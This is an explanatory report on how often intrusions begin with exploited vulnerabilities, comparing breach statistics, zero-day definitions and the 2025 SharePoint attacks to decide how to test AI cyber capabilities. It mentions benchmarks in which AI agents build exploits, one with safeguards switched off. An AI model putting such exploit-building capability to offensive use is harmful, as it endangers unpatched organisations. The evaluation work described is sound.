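# How often real intrusions exploit known vulnerabilities, and what the patch gap implies for assessing AI

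## What known and unknown vulnerabilities are, and how attacks on them are recorded

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something the owner did not allow, such as reading files or running programs on a machine from across the internet. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw, and exploiting a vulnerability means using it against a real system. Makers correct vulnerabilities by releasing patches, which the owners of affected machines then have to install. An intruder can use a flaw that has no patch yet, called a zero-day, or one whose patch has been out for days or years but which the victim has not installed. Breach investigators, government agencies and security companies keep records that help estimate how common each route is. These records have recently become useful for testing AI systems for danger too, because the systems can now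 help with both kinds of attack and testers have to decide which kind to examine first.

### The life of one vulnerability

In this invented example, a company called Tarnbrook sells a VPN gateway, a device that sits between an office network and the internet and lets staff log in from home. Firewalls, routers and gateways like this are called edge devices. The table shows the history of one flaw in the gateway, up to the day one customer, a clinic, installs the patch.

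| Date | Event | Where the date survives |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | A Tarnbrook programmer introduces the flaw | Usually nowhere; records list affected versions without dates |
| 2 February 2026 | An outside researcher finds it | The researcher's notes |
| 9 February | The researcher reports it to Tarnbrook and sets a 90-day deadline, 10 May | Correspondence, sometimes a public log |
| 14 April | Tarnbrook releases a patch and a security advisory | The advisory |
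| 16 April | The CVE record appears | The CVE record |
| 24 April | A second researcher publishes exploit code | A public code archive |
| 28 April | Attackers exploit the flaw for the first time | Nowhere exactly; a sensor or an investigator may come close |
| 5 May | A catalog lists the flaw as exploited | The catalog |
| 6 May | Attackers break into the clinic | The clinic's investigation, if there is one |
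| 14 May | The first researcher publishes the full technical details | The researcher's website |
| 2 June | The clinic installs the patch | The clinic's own logs or its patch scanner |

Real vulnerabilities seldom have records this complete. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to reconstruct such timelines from public, machine-readable records for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a dated patch for only 590 and no date of the report to the vendor for any of them. Other sources do contain report dates. For instance, Google Project Zero's public log, *Reporting Transparency*, shows that Google's vulnerability research team reported a flaw in a macOS component to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The events also don't always happen in the order the table gives, as Bilge and Dumitras (2013) warned about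 their own version of the timeline in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*.

Many statistics depend on the date of a vulnerability's record in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public numbering system for vulnerabilities. According to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guidance page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, a numbering authority (often the vendor itself) first reserves an identifier and later publishes the record with a description and at least one public reference. Tarnbrook might have reserved its number in February without disclosing anything. Analysts often use the publication date as the date of disclosure, as Garrity (2026) does for the security company VulnCheck in *State of Exploitation 2026*. For Tarnbrook, that date is two days late, because the advisory was already out on 14 April. The error can be much larger for zero-days,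 many of which first become public with no CVE at all, according to *An empirical analysis of zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed by the zero day initiative* (2025).

The exploit code published on 24 April is not an attack, either. CISA does not count scanning, security research or proof-of-concept code (code that demonstrates that a flaw is exploitable) as active exploitation, but it does count failed attempts. The date exploit code is published is easy to confuse with the date of exploitation. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first run, 40% of the supposed exploitation dates were actually publication dates for exploit code, because one data collector had filed them under the wrong heading.

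The table can give 28 April as the definite date of first exploitation only because the case is invented. A real record gives the day by which somebody had noticed an attack, and the attacks may have begun well before then.

### Zero-day or known vulnerability

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the yearly review by Google's threat intelligence group, uses this definition. A known vulnerability, or n-day, is one that is public and has a patch at the time of the attack. Tarnbrook's patch was released on 14 April, so the attackers on 28 April exploited a known vulnerability. An attack on 30 March would have exploited a zero-day, even though Tarnbrook had already known of the flaw for seven weeks.

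The term "zero-day" describes attacks better than it describes flaws. Suppose someone did exploit the gateway on 30 March. The flaw would then go on that year's list of zero-days and stay there. But the intruders who reached the clinic on 6 May would still have used a known vulnerability, with a 22-day-old patch that the clinic could have installed. Bilge and Dumitras saw attacks on the zero-days in their data multiply after disclosure, so a count of zero-day vulnerabilities is a poor guide to the number of zero-day intrusions.

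Sources also differ in how they distinguish zero-days from n-days. Bilge and Dumitras ask whether exploitation came before public disclosure, regardless of whether a patch existed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) treats a CVE as a zero-day if the first known exploitation falls on or before the publication date of its record. Under that rule, an attack on Tarnbrook gateways on 15 April would be a zero-day attack, although the patch had come out the day before. The rule errs in the other direction when a vendor publishes a flaw three weeks before fixing it, because an attack in the second week counts as an n-day attack although no customer could have patched. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) notes that the terms vary between sources and describes a one-day as "disclosed but unpatched", which could mean that no patch exists or that the victim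 has not applied it. The patch test is preferable wherever the data allow it if the question is whether prompt updating would have stopped the attack, since that depends on when the patch came out.

### The patch gap, and what a patch gives away

The patch gap is the time between the release of a patch and its installation on a system that needs it. The clinic's gap lasted 49 days, from 14 April to 2 June. Nobody was attacking the flaw during the first 14 days, and the break-in came on day 22. A single CVE has as many patch gaps as there are machines with the flaw, and a customer who updated on the evening of 14 April had a gap of a few hours. Installing a patch does not remove intruders who are already inside, and the clinic's intruders had been there for almost four weeks when it installed the patch.

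Another delay often comes before this one. Suppose the flaw was in an open-source library that Tarnbrook builds into its gateway, and the library's maintainers corrected their public source code on 24 March. For the next 21 days, anyone could read the correction, but gateway owners had nothing to install. Willis (2025), writing for Google Project Zero, calls this the "upstream patch gap" and argues that it considerably lengthens the life of vulnerabilities, especially in chips and their drivers, where a fix passes through several companies before it reaches a user. The gap also makes the definitions harder to apply. An attack on a gateway on 3 April exploits a flaw that has been fixed in the library but not in the product, so for the clinic it is a zero-day attack. Public records are of limited help in classifying such cases because, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found, the first dated fix for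 most libraries is a distributor's package, which can come months after the original correction.

A fix is useful to attackers because it has to change the faulty code. Anyone with the versions from before and after the fix can compare them, and the differences point towards the flaw, which remains on every machine that has not updated. The advisory and the CVE record also describe the flaw in words. Defenders need this information to judge how urgent the update is and to write rules that detect attacks, and there is no obvious way to give it only to them. Withholding source code helps only partly, because compiled programs can also be compared. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on pairs of compiled programs, one vulnerable and one patched, with the usual safeguards switched off. On a small set of tasks, one agent produced working exploits more often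 with both programs than with the vulnerable one alone.

Researchers who report flaws try to reduce the effect by waiting to publish the details. Under the policy of Google Project Zero (2019), which the first researcher in the invented Tarnbrook case follows, a vendor has 90 days to produce a fix. If it meets that deadline, the details stay private for another 30 days while users update. The delay hinders only attackers who rely on the published details. In the Tarnbrook case, a second researcher worked from the patch and published exploit code after ten days.

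### Four kinds of record

The initial access vector is the first method an attacker used to get into an organization, such as an exploit, a stolen password, or phishing (a message that tricks someone into letting the attacker in). If the clinic's intruders exploited the gateway, collected passwords there and used them to open the patient database, the initial access vector is the exploit. Investigators cannot always trace an intrusion back to its first step. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) uses the first action that it can determine, so it may record a later step as the initial access vector when an earlier one left no trace.

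Breach reports record the initial access vectors of confirmed intrusions, meaning how the attackers first got in. They miss attacks that failed, went unnoticed or never reached the report's compilers. Verizon's DBIR pools anonymized cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Mandiant's M-Trends covers intrusions that the security company investigated itself. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorized. It classes an attack that only knocks a service offline as an incident and usually leaves it out of the breach figures.

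Catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities record that someone has used a flaw, but not how many victims there were or when the attacks began or stopped. The best known is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists a flaw once it has a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. VulnCheck KEV is a larger commercial list that draws on many outside reporters and the company's own decoys. Verizon calls the CISA catalog "a timestamp and not a timeline". The date it gives for a flaw is the date of listing, which for Tarnbrook's flaw was a week after the first attack.

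Sensors and decoy machines (honeypots) record attack attempts as they arrive, but only those that reach them after they are set up, and their records don't show whether the same attack worked on anyone else. They are much better at detecting attackers who scan the whole internet than careful intruders with a few chosen targets. An abstract by Bilge and Dumitras, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (2012), describes zero-day attacks as unlikely to appear in honeypots at all. Bilge and Dumitras instead took malicious files that the antivirus company Symantec had since linked to particular vulnerabilities, and searched its download records from 11 million real computers for copies that predated disclosure. This method finds attacks only in retrospect, and only if someone eventually recognizes them.

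Patch scanners check an organization's machines for known flaws. They show how long each vulnerability instance (one vulnerability on one machine) stays open, but not whether an attacker ever used it. They cannot detect zero-days, because they only check for flaws that are already public. Scanner data may also understate how long patching took. Verizon measures patching time from the scanner's first detection, so if the clinic's scanner first flagged the gateway on 21 April, the clinic would appear to have taken 42 days to patch it, although the patch had been out for 49.

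For the clinic, these records would fit together rather well. An investigator's file would identify the gateway as the way in, a decoy would record the first attempts around 28 April, the catalog would list confirmed exploitation by 5 May, and the scanner would show the patch missing until June. Researchers can rarely link real records this way. Verizon says it could not match outside knowledge of a particular breach to its own entries, because the entries are anonymous. Estimating what share of intrusions begins with a known, patched flaw therefore requires combining figures from different sets of victims and machines, with different gaps in each.

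### Two things an AI system might do

An AI system can help an attacker build an exploit for a published flaw or find a flaw that nobody has reported. On the Tarnbrook timeline, the first would happen after the flaw was published on 14 April, and the second before the outside researcher reported it in February.

Test designers mostly separate these two capabilities. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) give an AI agent an input that triggers a real vulnerability and ask it to build a working exploit, so the agent does not have to find the vulnerability itself. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports results on vulnerabilities that had no public advisory or fix at the time of testing separately from results on disclosed ones. But a test can end up mixing the two. In the web attack tasks of *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents reported real flaws beyond the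 chosen targets. Some were already public, and others were zero-days, including one in ComfyUI, a widely used program for generating media with AI.

Skill at building exploits helps intruders attack both known and unknown vulnerabilities, since even a newly found flaw is no use to them until someone builds an exploit for it. Skill at discovery helps them only with zero-day attacks. It also helps defenders, because a vendor who finds a flaw first can fix it before anyone exploits it. Charrier and colleagues expect that in 2026 attackers will use AI to speed up discovery and exploit development, and defenders will use AI agents to find and help patch flaws early. Building exploits faster helps attackers only against machines that are still unpatched when the exploit is ready.

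People who assess AI systems have limited time to test for both exploits of published flaws and zero-days. If exploits of published flaws are the more immediate danger, assessors should start by giving the system a known vulnerability and measuring how quickly and reliably it produces a working attack. Those tests leave out the discovery of new vulnerabilities, which is the most important step if zero-days are the more immediate danger, and in that case assessors should spend their time testing discovery. The choice depends on how intruders currently get in, how soon after a patch is released they attack, and how many machines are still unpatched at that point.

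## How to find the share of intrusions that begin with an exploited vulnerability

The share is the number of intrusions whose initial access vector was an exploit, divided by a total. Published figures differ mainly because the people who compile them choose different totals and treat intrusions with an unknown initial access vector differently.

The 2026 DBIR covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Verizon found that 31% of them began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Credential abuse (getting in with somebody else's login details) was the most common starting point the previous year, at 22%, but fell to 13%. Phishing stayed at 16%.

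### The denominator behind the 31%

Verizon calculates the share from 20,023 of its 22,624 breaches. It leaves out breaches caused by an employee's mistake, such as sending a letter to the wrong patient, and those in which insiders misused access they already had. About 6,200 of the remaining breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, which is 31% of the breaches that required a way in and 27% of all breaches. Verizon's website gives the figure as 31% "of breaches" without mentioning the exclusions.

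The exclusion matters most where mistakes are common. In public administration, Verizon gives exploitation as the first step in 40% of breaches but finds hacking of any kind in only 38%. Exploitation is a kind of hacking, so the 40% must be a share of a smaller set of breaches. Outsiders were behind 56% of the sector's breaches, and mistakes and misuse by staff make up most of the rest, so exploits began about 22% of all its breaches (40% of 56%). Other figures in the same chapter support this estimate. Of 661 breaches with a known hacking method, 82% involved an exploit, which makes 542, or 22% of the sector's 2,410. The 40% is the more useful figure for defending a government network, but someone asking how citizens' data gets out needs the 22%.

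Unexplained cases can change the result even more. Suppose a firm handles 100 intrusions, traces 24 to an exploit and 51 to something else, and never learns how the other 25 began. It can report an exploit share of 24% of all cases or 32% of the cases it traced, but the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 49%.

The 31% is probably closer to a minimum than to a best estimate, because Verizon's sample seems to include breaches whose first step is unclear. Verizon says it leaves unknown values out of its sample sizes, which would make the 31% a share of solved cases, but the sample looks too large for that. Subtracting the breaches that Verizon classes as errors (1,750), privilege misuse (766) and lost or stolen equipment (88) from the total leaves 20,020, almost exactly the sample size. Either the contributors know how nearly every intrusion began, which is hard to believe, or the unclear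 cases are still in the sample, perhaps under "Other". Exploitation, phishing, credential abuse and pretexting (a newly tracked method, at 6%) together cover at most 66% of the sample. The remaining third contains rarer methods and probably many unexplained cases, some of which will have started with an exploit.

### First step or any step

In pretexting, the attacker uses an invented story to talk the victim into helping, often by phone. For example, a caller might persuade a help desk to reset an employee's password, then log in with the new one. The 2026 DBIR can record pretexting as the first step in this case. Earlier editions did not track pretexting as an initial vector, so they could count the login as credential abuse. According to Verizon, credential abuse would have been 16% instead of 13% without the new category, so the change in categories accounts for a third of its nine-point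 fall. Exploitation would still have led credential abuse, by 15 points instead of 18.

Credential abuse overtakes exploitation if one counts methods used at any point in a breach, appearing in 39% of breaches compared with 32% for exploitation. Intruders seldom use exploits after the first step, but stolen passwords are useful throughout. In the Tarnbrook example, the clinic's intruders started with an exploit and also used stolen passwords. That breach would count only as exploitation in a tally of first steps, but as both exploitation and credential abuse in a tally of methods used at any point.

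The first step of an intrusion is the better measure of how much harm depends on attackers' skill with exploits. It is still imperfect, because some intruders who used an exploit would otherwise have bought a password.

Matching ransomware victims with records of leaked credentials gives only weak evidence about how the attackers got in. Verizon did this and found that 73% of victims had a leak within the year. Half of those had one in the 95 days before the attackers named them publicly. But the small organizations in these data had a median of seven leaks a year. If seven leaks fell on random days, about 88% of all days would have at least one leak in the 95 days before them, so a recent leak could easily be a coincidence. The 73% is also not comparable to the 31%, because the two figures measure different things.

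### Sectors and regions

The table gives the DBIR's initial access figures by sector, business size and region, in percent.

| Group | Exploited vulnerability | Phishing | Credential abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches in the sample | 31 | 16 | 13 |
| Retail | 42 | 9 | 14 |
| Public administration | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Manufacturing | 38 | 13 | 11 |
| Education | 34 | 22 | 8 |
| Small and medium-sized businesses | 26 | 9 | 13 |
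| Finance and insurance | 22 | 20 | 15 |
| Healthcare | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 47 | 28 | 6 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 44 | 20 | 5 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 42 | 15 | 25 |
| Northern America | 30 | 12 | 20 |

Exploitation ranks first in every row, but its lead is not always meaningful. In finance it is two percentage points ahead of phishing, and with a sample of at most 1,300 breaches, sampling error alone is more than two points in either direction.

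Breaches began with an exploited vulnerability in 38% of manufacturing cases and 20% of healthcare cases. Part of that gap may come from differences in how fully breaches are documented. The three vectors in the table account for 62% of manufacturing breaches but only 45% of healthcare breaches, so more than half of the healthcare breaches began in another way or have no recorded vector. Among breaches with one of the three vectors, the exploitation shares are 61% and 44%, a smaller but still clear difference. Verizon also warns that reporting rules, outside scrutiny and sample size vary between industries.

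Three of the four regional figures are far above the overall 31%, and the fourth is only a point below it. If they use the same kind of denominator as the overall figure, the average across the four regions is about 38%, and the roughly 4,600 breaches that belong to none of these regions must include hardly any recorded exploits. Most of those breaches probably have records that show neither where the victim was nor how the attacker got in. This is another reason to suspect that the 31% is low.

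### Mandiant's cases

In Mandiant's series, exploits were the initial vector in 32% of 2025 cases, ahead of voice phishing (11%), prior compromise (10%) and email phishing (6%) (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Exploits led for the sixth year in a row. They have only just taken the lead in Verizon's cases, so "exploits overtook passwords in 2025" is true of Verizon's cases but not of intrusions in general.

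The two series are largely independent. Neither Mandiant nor its owner, Google, is on Verizon's list of contributors, although Verizon can still learn of the same victim through an insurer, the police or a public disclosure. The 31% and 32% figures are so close partly by luck, because the cases differ. Financial firms make up 14.6% of Mandiant's targets and about 6% of Verizon's breaches. Exploitation is relatively rare in Verizon's financial cases, so a larger financial share should lower Mandiant's figure, and something else must raise it. Espionage is one possible cause, since Kutscher describes a high number of espionage cases and says that the groups behind them deliberately target edge devices.

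Kutscher does not say whether the 32% is a share of all Mandiant's cases or only of those with an identified vector. The cases without one are unlikely to resemble the rest. He gives the example of Brickstorm, a malicious program that intruders install on network appliances, where it has stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time anyone finds the program, the record of how it got there is gone. Cases like this would hide exploits in particular, though stolen passwords can also go unrecognized because a login with a valid password looks much like any other.

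The most common vector in Mandiant's ransomware cases is prior compromise, not exploitation. Prior compromise, in which another group had already broken in and handed over its access, accounts for 30% of cases, double its share in 2024. The median handover took 22 seconds in 2025, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. Kutscher says the groups that get in first use methods such as malicious advertisements and fake web pages that trick people into running a command. Some may also use exploits, which the category would hide. Verizon does not list prior compromise among its main vectors, so the same ransomware attack could count as an exploit in Verizon's data and as prior compromise in Mandiant's.

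A ranking that puts exploitation lower may therefore describe the same attacks with different categories. Before concluding that two series conflict, a reader should check whether both have a category for access that came from another group, and whether both separate voice phishing from email phishing. Combining the two kinds of phishing raises phishing's share and can move it above exploitation. In Mandiant's data, the combined share would be 17%, and exploitation would still rank first.

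### How much of the rise could come from collection

The increase from 20% to 31% in one year is too large for random error to explain, since Verizon puts its maximum sampling margin for breaches at 0.9 points either way. But Verizon also changed how it collects cases for the 2026 edition, adding contributors and expanding its bulk collection of data from large public extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups.

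Collecting breaches in bulk can raise or lower the share. When one group exploits one flaw in one product, investigators who find out how it got in can apply that finding to every victim, so a campaign with 300 victims adds 300 breaches that began with an exploit. Lists of ransomware victims tend to lower the share. The gangs that publish them usually don't say how they got in, and Verizon warns that they also relist old victims and invent new ones. Such entries would increase the total number of breaches without increasing the number attributed to exploits.

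For new collection alone to raise the share of breaches that began with an exploit from 20% to 31%, the added cases would have to make up at least about 14% of Verizon's sample, or 2,750 breaches. This minimum assumes that every added case began with an exploit and that exploits still began 20% of the sort of cases Verizon already collected. If *x* is the added cases' share of the sample, then 20(1 − *x*) + 100*x* = 31. If only half of the added cases began with an exploit, they would have to make up 37% of the sample, or about 7,300 breaches.

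Campaigns could conceivably supply that many. The criminal campaign against Oracle's E-Business Suite, a business management program, hit more than 100 organizations, according to Verizon, so it would take more than twenty campaigns of that size. Verizon's chronology of the year says that attacks on Ivanti's remote-access products and on Microsoft's SharePoint each hit hundreds of networks. About ten campaigns of that size would be enough if contributors confirmed a breach at nearly every victim. That is a demanding condition, but Verizon does attribute a rise in exploitation within simple web application attacks partly to "several large cases".

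Some evidence suggests that the rise is not just due to changes in data collection. Verizon says exploitation has grown continually since its 2024 edition, before the latest expansion of its data. In Northern America, espionage was the motive in 3% of breaches, but 30% began with an exploit. Among small and medium-sized businesses, where practically all attackers wanted money, the share was 26%. Data from espionage campaigns can hardly explain those figures, though data from extortion campaigns might. A fair test would need last year's figures for the same groups.

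Exploitation's share can also grow because other routes become rarer. If credential abuse had fallen from 22 breaches to 13 in an original 100 and nothing else had changed, exploitation's share would have risen from 20% to 22%. That would explain two points of the eleven-point rise, and part of the fall in credential abuse came only from recategorizing breaches.

Verizon could settle whether the jump is real by recalculating both years using only the contributors present in both, or by counting each campaign once, however many victims it had. The 2026 edition does neither. The level of around 30% is better supported than the jump because Mandiant's own investigations give a similar figure. The jump is weak evidence that attackers changed their methods in 2025, and even weaker evidence that AI caused such a change.

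### Known, unpatched or just exploited

The DBIR's 31% is the share of breaches that begin with any exploited vulnerability, whether or not a patch existed. The report does not divide that figure into zero-days and known vulnerabilities, so it does not show that 31% of breaches begin with "known" or "unpatched" ones.

Verizon's wording makes it easy to misread the 31% as covering only known vulnerabilities. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), follows the figure directly with a claim that attackers use AI to exploit "known vulnerabilities" faster. The full report points to "unpatched or otherwise exposed systems" when discussing the growth of exploitation, and it describes ransomware victims among small businesses as having had unpatched vulnerabilities in edge devices. An unpatched vulnerability isn't necessarily a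 known one, however, since a flaw for which no patch exists is also unpatched.

The same report's cases include zero-days. Verizon calls the Oracle flaw a zero-day, says that many of its victims were in education, and names it as a cause of healthcare breaches. The report's chronology also lists zero-day attacks on products from Ivanti, SAP, Citrix and Cisco. The report doesn't give the number of breaches that followed from zero-days, so a reader can't subtract them.

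The 31% figure combines recorded exploitation of known vulnerabilities and of zero-days, so it is an upper limit on each one's share of the breaches in the sample. An accurate sentence would be: "In Verizon's cases from November 2024 to October 2025, an exploited vulnerability was the first identified step in 31% of breaches, not counting errors and insider misuse." Replacing "exploited" with "known" would require evidence from another source.

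About 31% of recorded breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, whether or not the flaw was already known. That is enough to make AI exploitation worth testing, but it doesn't show whether to test first for building exploits for published flaws or for discovering new ones. Someone who thought the 31% covered only known vulnerabilities could wrongly conclude that building exploits for published flaws is the main danger and that discovery hardly matters.

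### A checklist for any such percentage

1. Find the denominator. Check whether it includes employees' mistakes, insider misuse and attacks that took no data.
2. Find out what happened to cases with an unknown first step. If they are still in the denominator, treat the figure as a minimum. If the compiler removed them, look for their number and work out the range, as in the example of the 100 intrusions.
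3. Check whether the figure refers to the first step or to any step.
4. Compare the list of categories with last year's and with the other series. New categories such as pretexting, and broad ones such as prior compromise, take cases away from their neighbors.
5. Look at who supplied the cases and whether that changed. Be wary of a rise that coincides with new contributors or bulk collection.
6. Look for a split between zero-days and known vulnerabilities. If there is none, write "exploited vulnerabilities" and nothing narrower.
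7. Don't read the share as a risk. An organization does not have a 31% chance of a break-in through an exploit. The figure describes organizations that had already suffered a breach which somebody noticed and recorded.

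## How to separate zero-day exploitation from exploitation of known vulnerabilities

Verizon's 31% and Mandiant's 32% both combine zero-days with known vulnerabilities. Other sources publish a separate zero-day share, ranging from under a quarter to almost three quarters. These are all shares of vulnerabilities, but people who quote them usually want to know the share of victims, which can be very different.

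### One flaw, five groups and 400 victims

Suppose two groups find a flaw in a file server, break into 40 organizations before the maker releases a patch, and then stop. Three other groups build their own exploits and break into 360 more organizations that haven't installed the patch.

| Unit | Before the patch | Total | Zero-day share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Groups | 2 | 5 | 40% |
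| Victims | 40 | 400 | 10% |

The share by vulnerability is 100% because a single attack before the patch makes the flaw a zero-day. It would still be 100% if the early groups had hit one organization and the later groups had hit 40,000. The share by group gives a group with one victim the same weight as a group with 300.

The zero-day share of campaigns depends on how intrusions are grouped. Kutscher defines a campaign as a set of intrusions by one attacker, or by several in cooperation, with a single objective and multiple targets. When unrelated attackers run parallel campaigns around the same flaw, he calls those campaigns together a global event. The invented case therefore counts as five campaigns, 40% of them zero-day, if each group worked alone, or as one global event that began with a zero-day. Campaigns can also continue past the patch date. If the two early groups had hit another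 60 organizations after the patch, the zero-day share by group would have stayed at 40%, but the share by victim would have fallen to 9% (40 of 460).

The share by vulnerability measures how often attackers exploit a flaw before the vendor fixes it. The share by victim measures the proportion of break-ins that patching promptly could not have prevented, so it comes closer to measuring harm. An AI system that only speeds up building exploits from patches would add to the 360 later victims, while one that finds new flaws could add to the 40 early ones.

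However, the share by victim can understate the importance of discovery, because it doesn't show whether the later break-ins would have happened without the early ones. If the maker learned of the flaw only because of the early attacks, then the patch and the 360 break-ins that followed it might not have happened if the two groups hadn't found the flaw. But a friendly researcher might have reported the same flaw a month later, and the patch would still have exposed customers who were slow to install it.

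### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

In July 2025, attackers broke into servers around the world running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization, using a combination of flaws known as ToolShell. Kutscher reports that at least two groups exploited one of the flaws, CVE-2025-53770, as a zero-day, and that three more began exploiting it after Microsoft released patches on 20 and 21 July. As in the invented case, the zero-day share is 100% by vulnerability and about 40% by group. He doesn't give the number of victims before and after the patches.

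Dividing the victims depends on the exact dates, because Microsoft patched SharePoint twice that month. ToolShell originally combined two other flaws, CVE-2025-49706, which gets past the login, and CVE-2025-49704, which lets the attacker run code. Researchers had shown both flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. The dates below come mainly from Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) and *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) by Eye Security, the Dutch company that raised the alarm.

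| July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | Earliest attempts that Microsoft found to exploit the original two flaws |
| 8 | Microsoft releases patches for them |
| 17 | First wave of attacks that Eye Security found, probably a test |
| 18 | A much more successful wave; one group starts deploying ransomware |
| 19 | Another wave; Microsoft warns customers of active attacks |
| 20 | CISA adds CVE-2025-53770 to its catalog |
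| 20–21 | Microsoft releases patches for two new flaws, CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771, which get around the earlier fixes |
| 21 onwards | Further waves |

Sources disagree about which flaws the attackers used from 17 to 19 July. Eye Security first called the attacks zero-day exploitation but withdrew the term on 29 July. It now says the attackers used the original two flaws against servers that lacked the patch released on 8 July. Sophos' *SharePoint ToolShell vulnerabilities being exploited in the wild* (2025) reports that attackers were exploiting a new zero-day. According to Rapid7's *ToolShell Exploitation Threat Report*, attackers quickly moved to the flaws that bypass the patch and then scaled up. Microsoft's page doesn't settle the matter, because it describes a malicious file, spinstall0.aspx, in its account of attacks on the original flaws but elsewhere lists the same file as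 a sign of CVE-2025-53770 exploitation.

The disagreement hardly affects the count by vulnerability, because ToolShell belongs on a list of zero-days either way. Attackers were trying the original flaws a day before they were patched and, if Kutscher is right, also exploiting a bypass flaw before it was patched.

The share of victims hit through a zero-day could be close to zero or well above half, depending almost entirely on whether the attackers of 17 to 19 July used the original flaws or the bypass. Eye Security scanned more than 23,000 SharePoint servers and found over 400 compromised systems. If the attackers used the original flaws, all of their victims could have protected themselves with a patch that was more than a week old. If they used the bypass, all of their victims were zero-day victims, and may well have been the majority of all victims, since Eye Security calls the wave of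 18 July "widely successful".

Kutscher's account is the better evidence on whether anyone exploited the bypass before its patch. It came out months later and draws on investigations inside victims' networks, whereas Eye Security mostly examined servers from outside. But his counts of groups don't show that Eye Security was wrong about most of the attacks, because two groups can exploit a zero-day while most victims are compromised through older flaws.

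The total number of victims is also uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally* reports an early count by Eye Security of 396 compromised systems at at least 145 organizations. Counting each system as a victim would overstate the number of victims by a factor of up to 2.7. Eye Security's scan also looked for the file spinstall0.aspx, which not every attacker left behind. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Threat detection for SharePoint vulnerabilities* describes an intrusion with no trace of that file, in which exploitation occurred 14 days before patches were released. The scan would have missed it. If early intruders generally left fewer traces than later ones, the scan would have missed more zero-day victims than victims of known vulnerabilities.

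Even the number of groups depends on who counts them. Microsoft names three groups that tried to exploit SharePoint before the second round of patches, one more than Kutscher's minimum. Security companies define groups from the traces they see, such as shared tools and servers, so two companies can divide the same people differently, and one company may later merge groups it used to track separately.

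### Would an available patch have stopped it?

To classify an intrusion, an investigator can ask whether the attack would have failed if the victim had installed every patch available that day. If so, the intruder depended on a known vulnerability; if not, the intrusion was a zero-day attack. To answer, the investigator needs to know the date of entry, the flaws the attack required, and the release date of the earliest patch that would have blocked any one of them.

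For example, suppose intruders used ToolShell to enter a SharePoint server on 18 July. If the server already had the patches of 8 July, the intruders must have used the bypass, so the intrusion counts as zero-day exploitation. If it lacked those patches, the intrusion should be counted separately as unknown until investigators can determine from the server's logs which flaws the intruders used.

The test also handles attacks that combine several flaws. Charrier and colleagues describe an exploit for a SonicWall remote-access appliance that uses three:

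- a flaw that gives an intruder a session as the administrator, which SonicWall patched in January 2025
- a flaw that lets the intruder run commands, which SonicWall fixed in March 2024 without announcing it or giving it a CVE
- a flaw that turns limited access into full control, which was a zero-day until December 2025

This exploit adds a zero-day to any list of vulnerabilities. But an intruder could reach the zero-day only from inside the appliance, and an up-to-date appliance would have stopped the observed attack before that point. In a count of victims, the attack therefore belongs under known vulnerabilities. The attack also depended on the March 2024 flaw, which would be missing from any catalog that requires a CVE.

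The opposite mistake is possible too. If an intruder gets in through a zero-day and then uses an old, unpatched flaw to reach other machines, a record that lists only the old flaw would make the break-in look preventable.

### Why VulnCheck has 256 and Google has 90

The largest count by vulnerability comes from VulnCheck. Garrity lists 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Of these, 254 were exploited on or before the day their CVE record appeared and two had no published record, for a total of 256 (28.96%). Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in the same year, but the two counts differ in several ways.

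VulnCheck compares the date of first exploitation with the date the CVE record was published, and Google compares it with the date the patch was released. If attackers first exploit a flaw after its patch is released but before its CVE record is published, VulnCheck includes it in its 256, but Google doesn't count it as a zero-day. Garrity himself warns that not every vulnerability exploited on the day its CVE record is published is a zero-day.

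Late CVE records increase VulnCheck's figure further. VulnCheck can issue CVEs, and it published the records for 81 of the 884 vulnerabilities. When someone creates a record because attackers are already using a flaw, exploitation necessarily comes before publication, however old the patch is. If all 81 were among the 256, removing them would leave 175 of 803, or 22%. The real effect is probably smaller, since some of the 81 may have been first attacked after publication. Other organizations also issue records late, but Garrity doesn't say how often.

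The two lists also cover different products. VulnCheck's 884 vulnerabilities affect 672 products from 518 vendors. Content management systems (the software behind many websites, especially WordPress and its plugins) account for 163 of these vulnerabilities. Operating systems account for 66 of VulnCheck's 884 but 39 of Google's 90. VulnCheck includes old vulnerabilities if the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025, whereas Google counts only those disclosed that year. All of Google's 90 now have patches, so they cannot include flaws that will never be fixed, such as those in cameras their makers no longer support.

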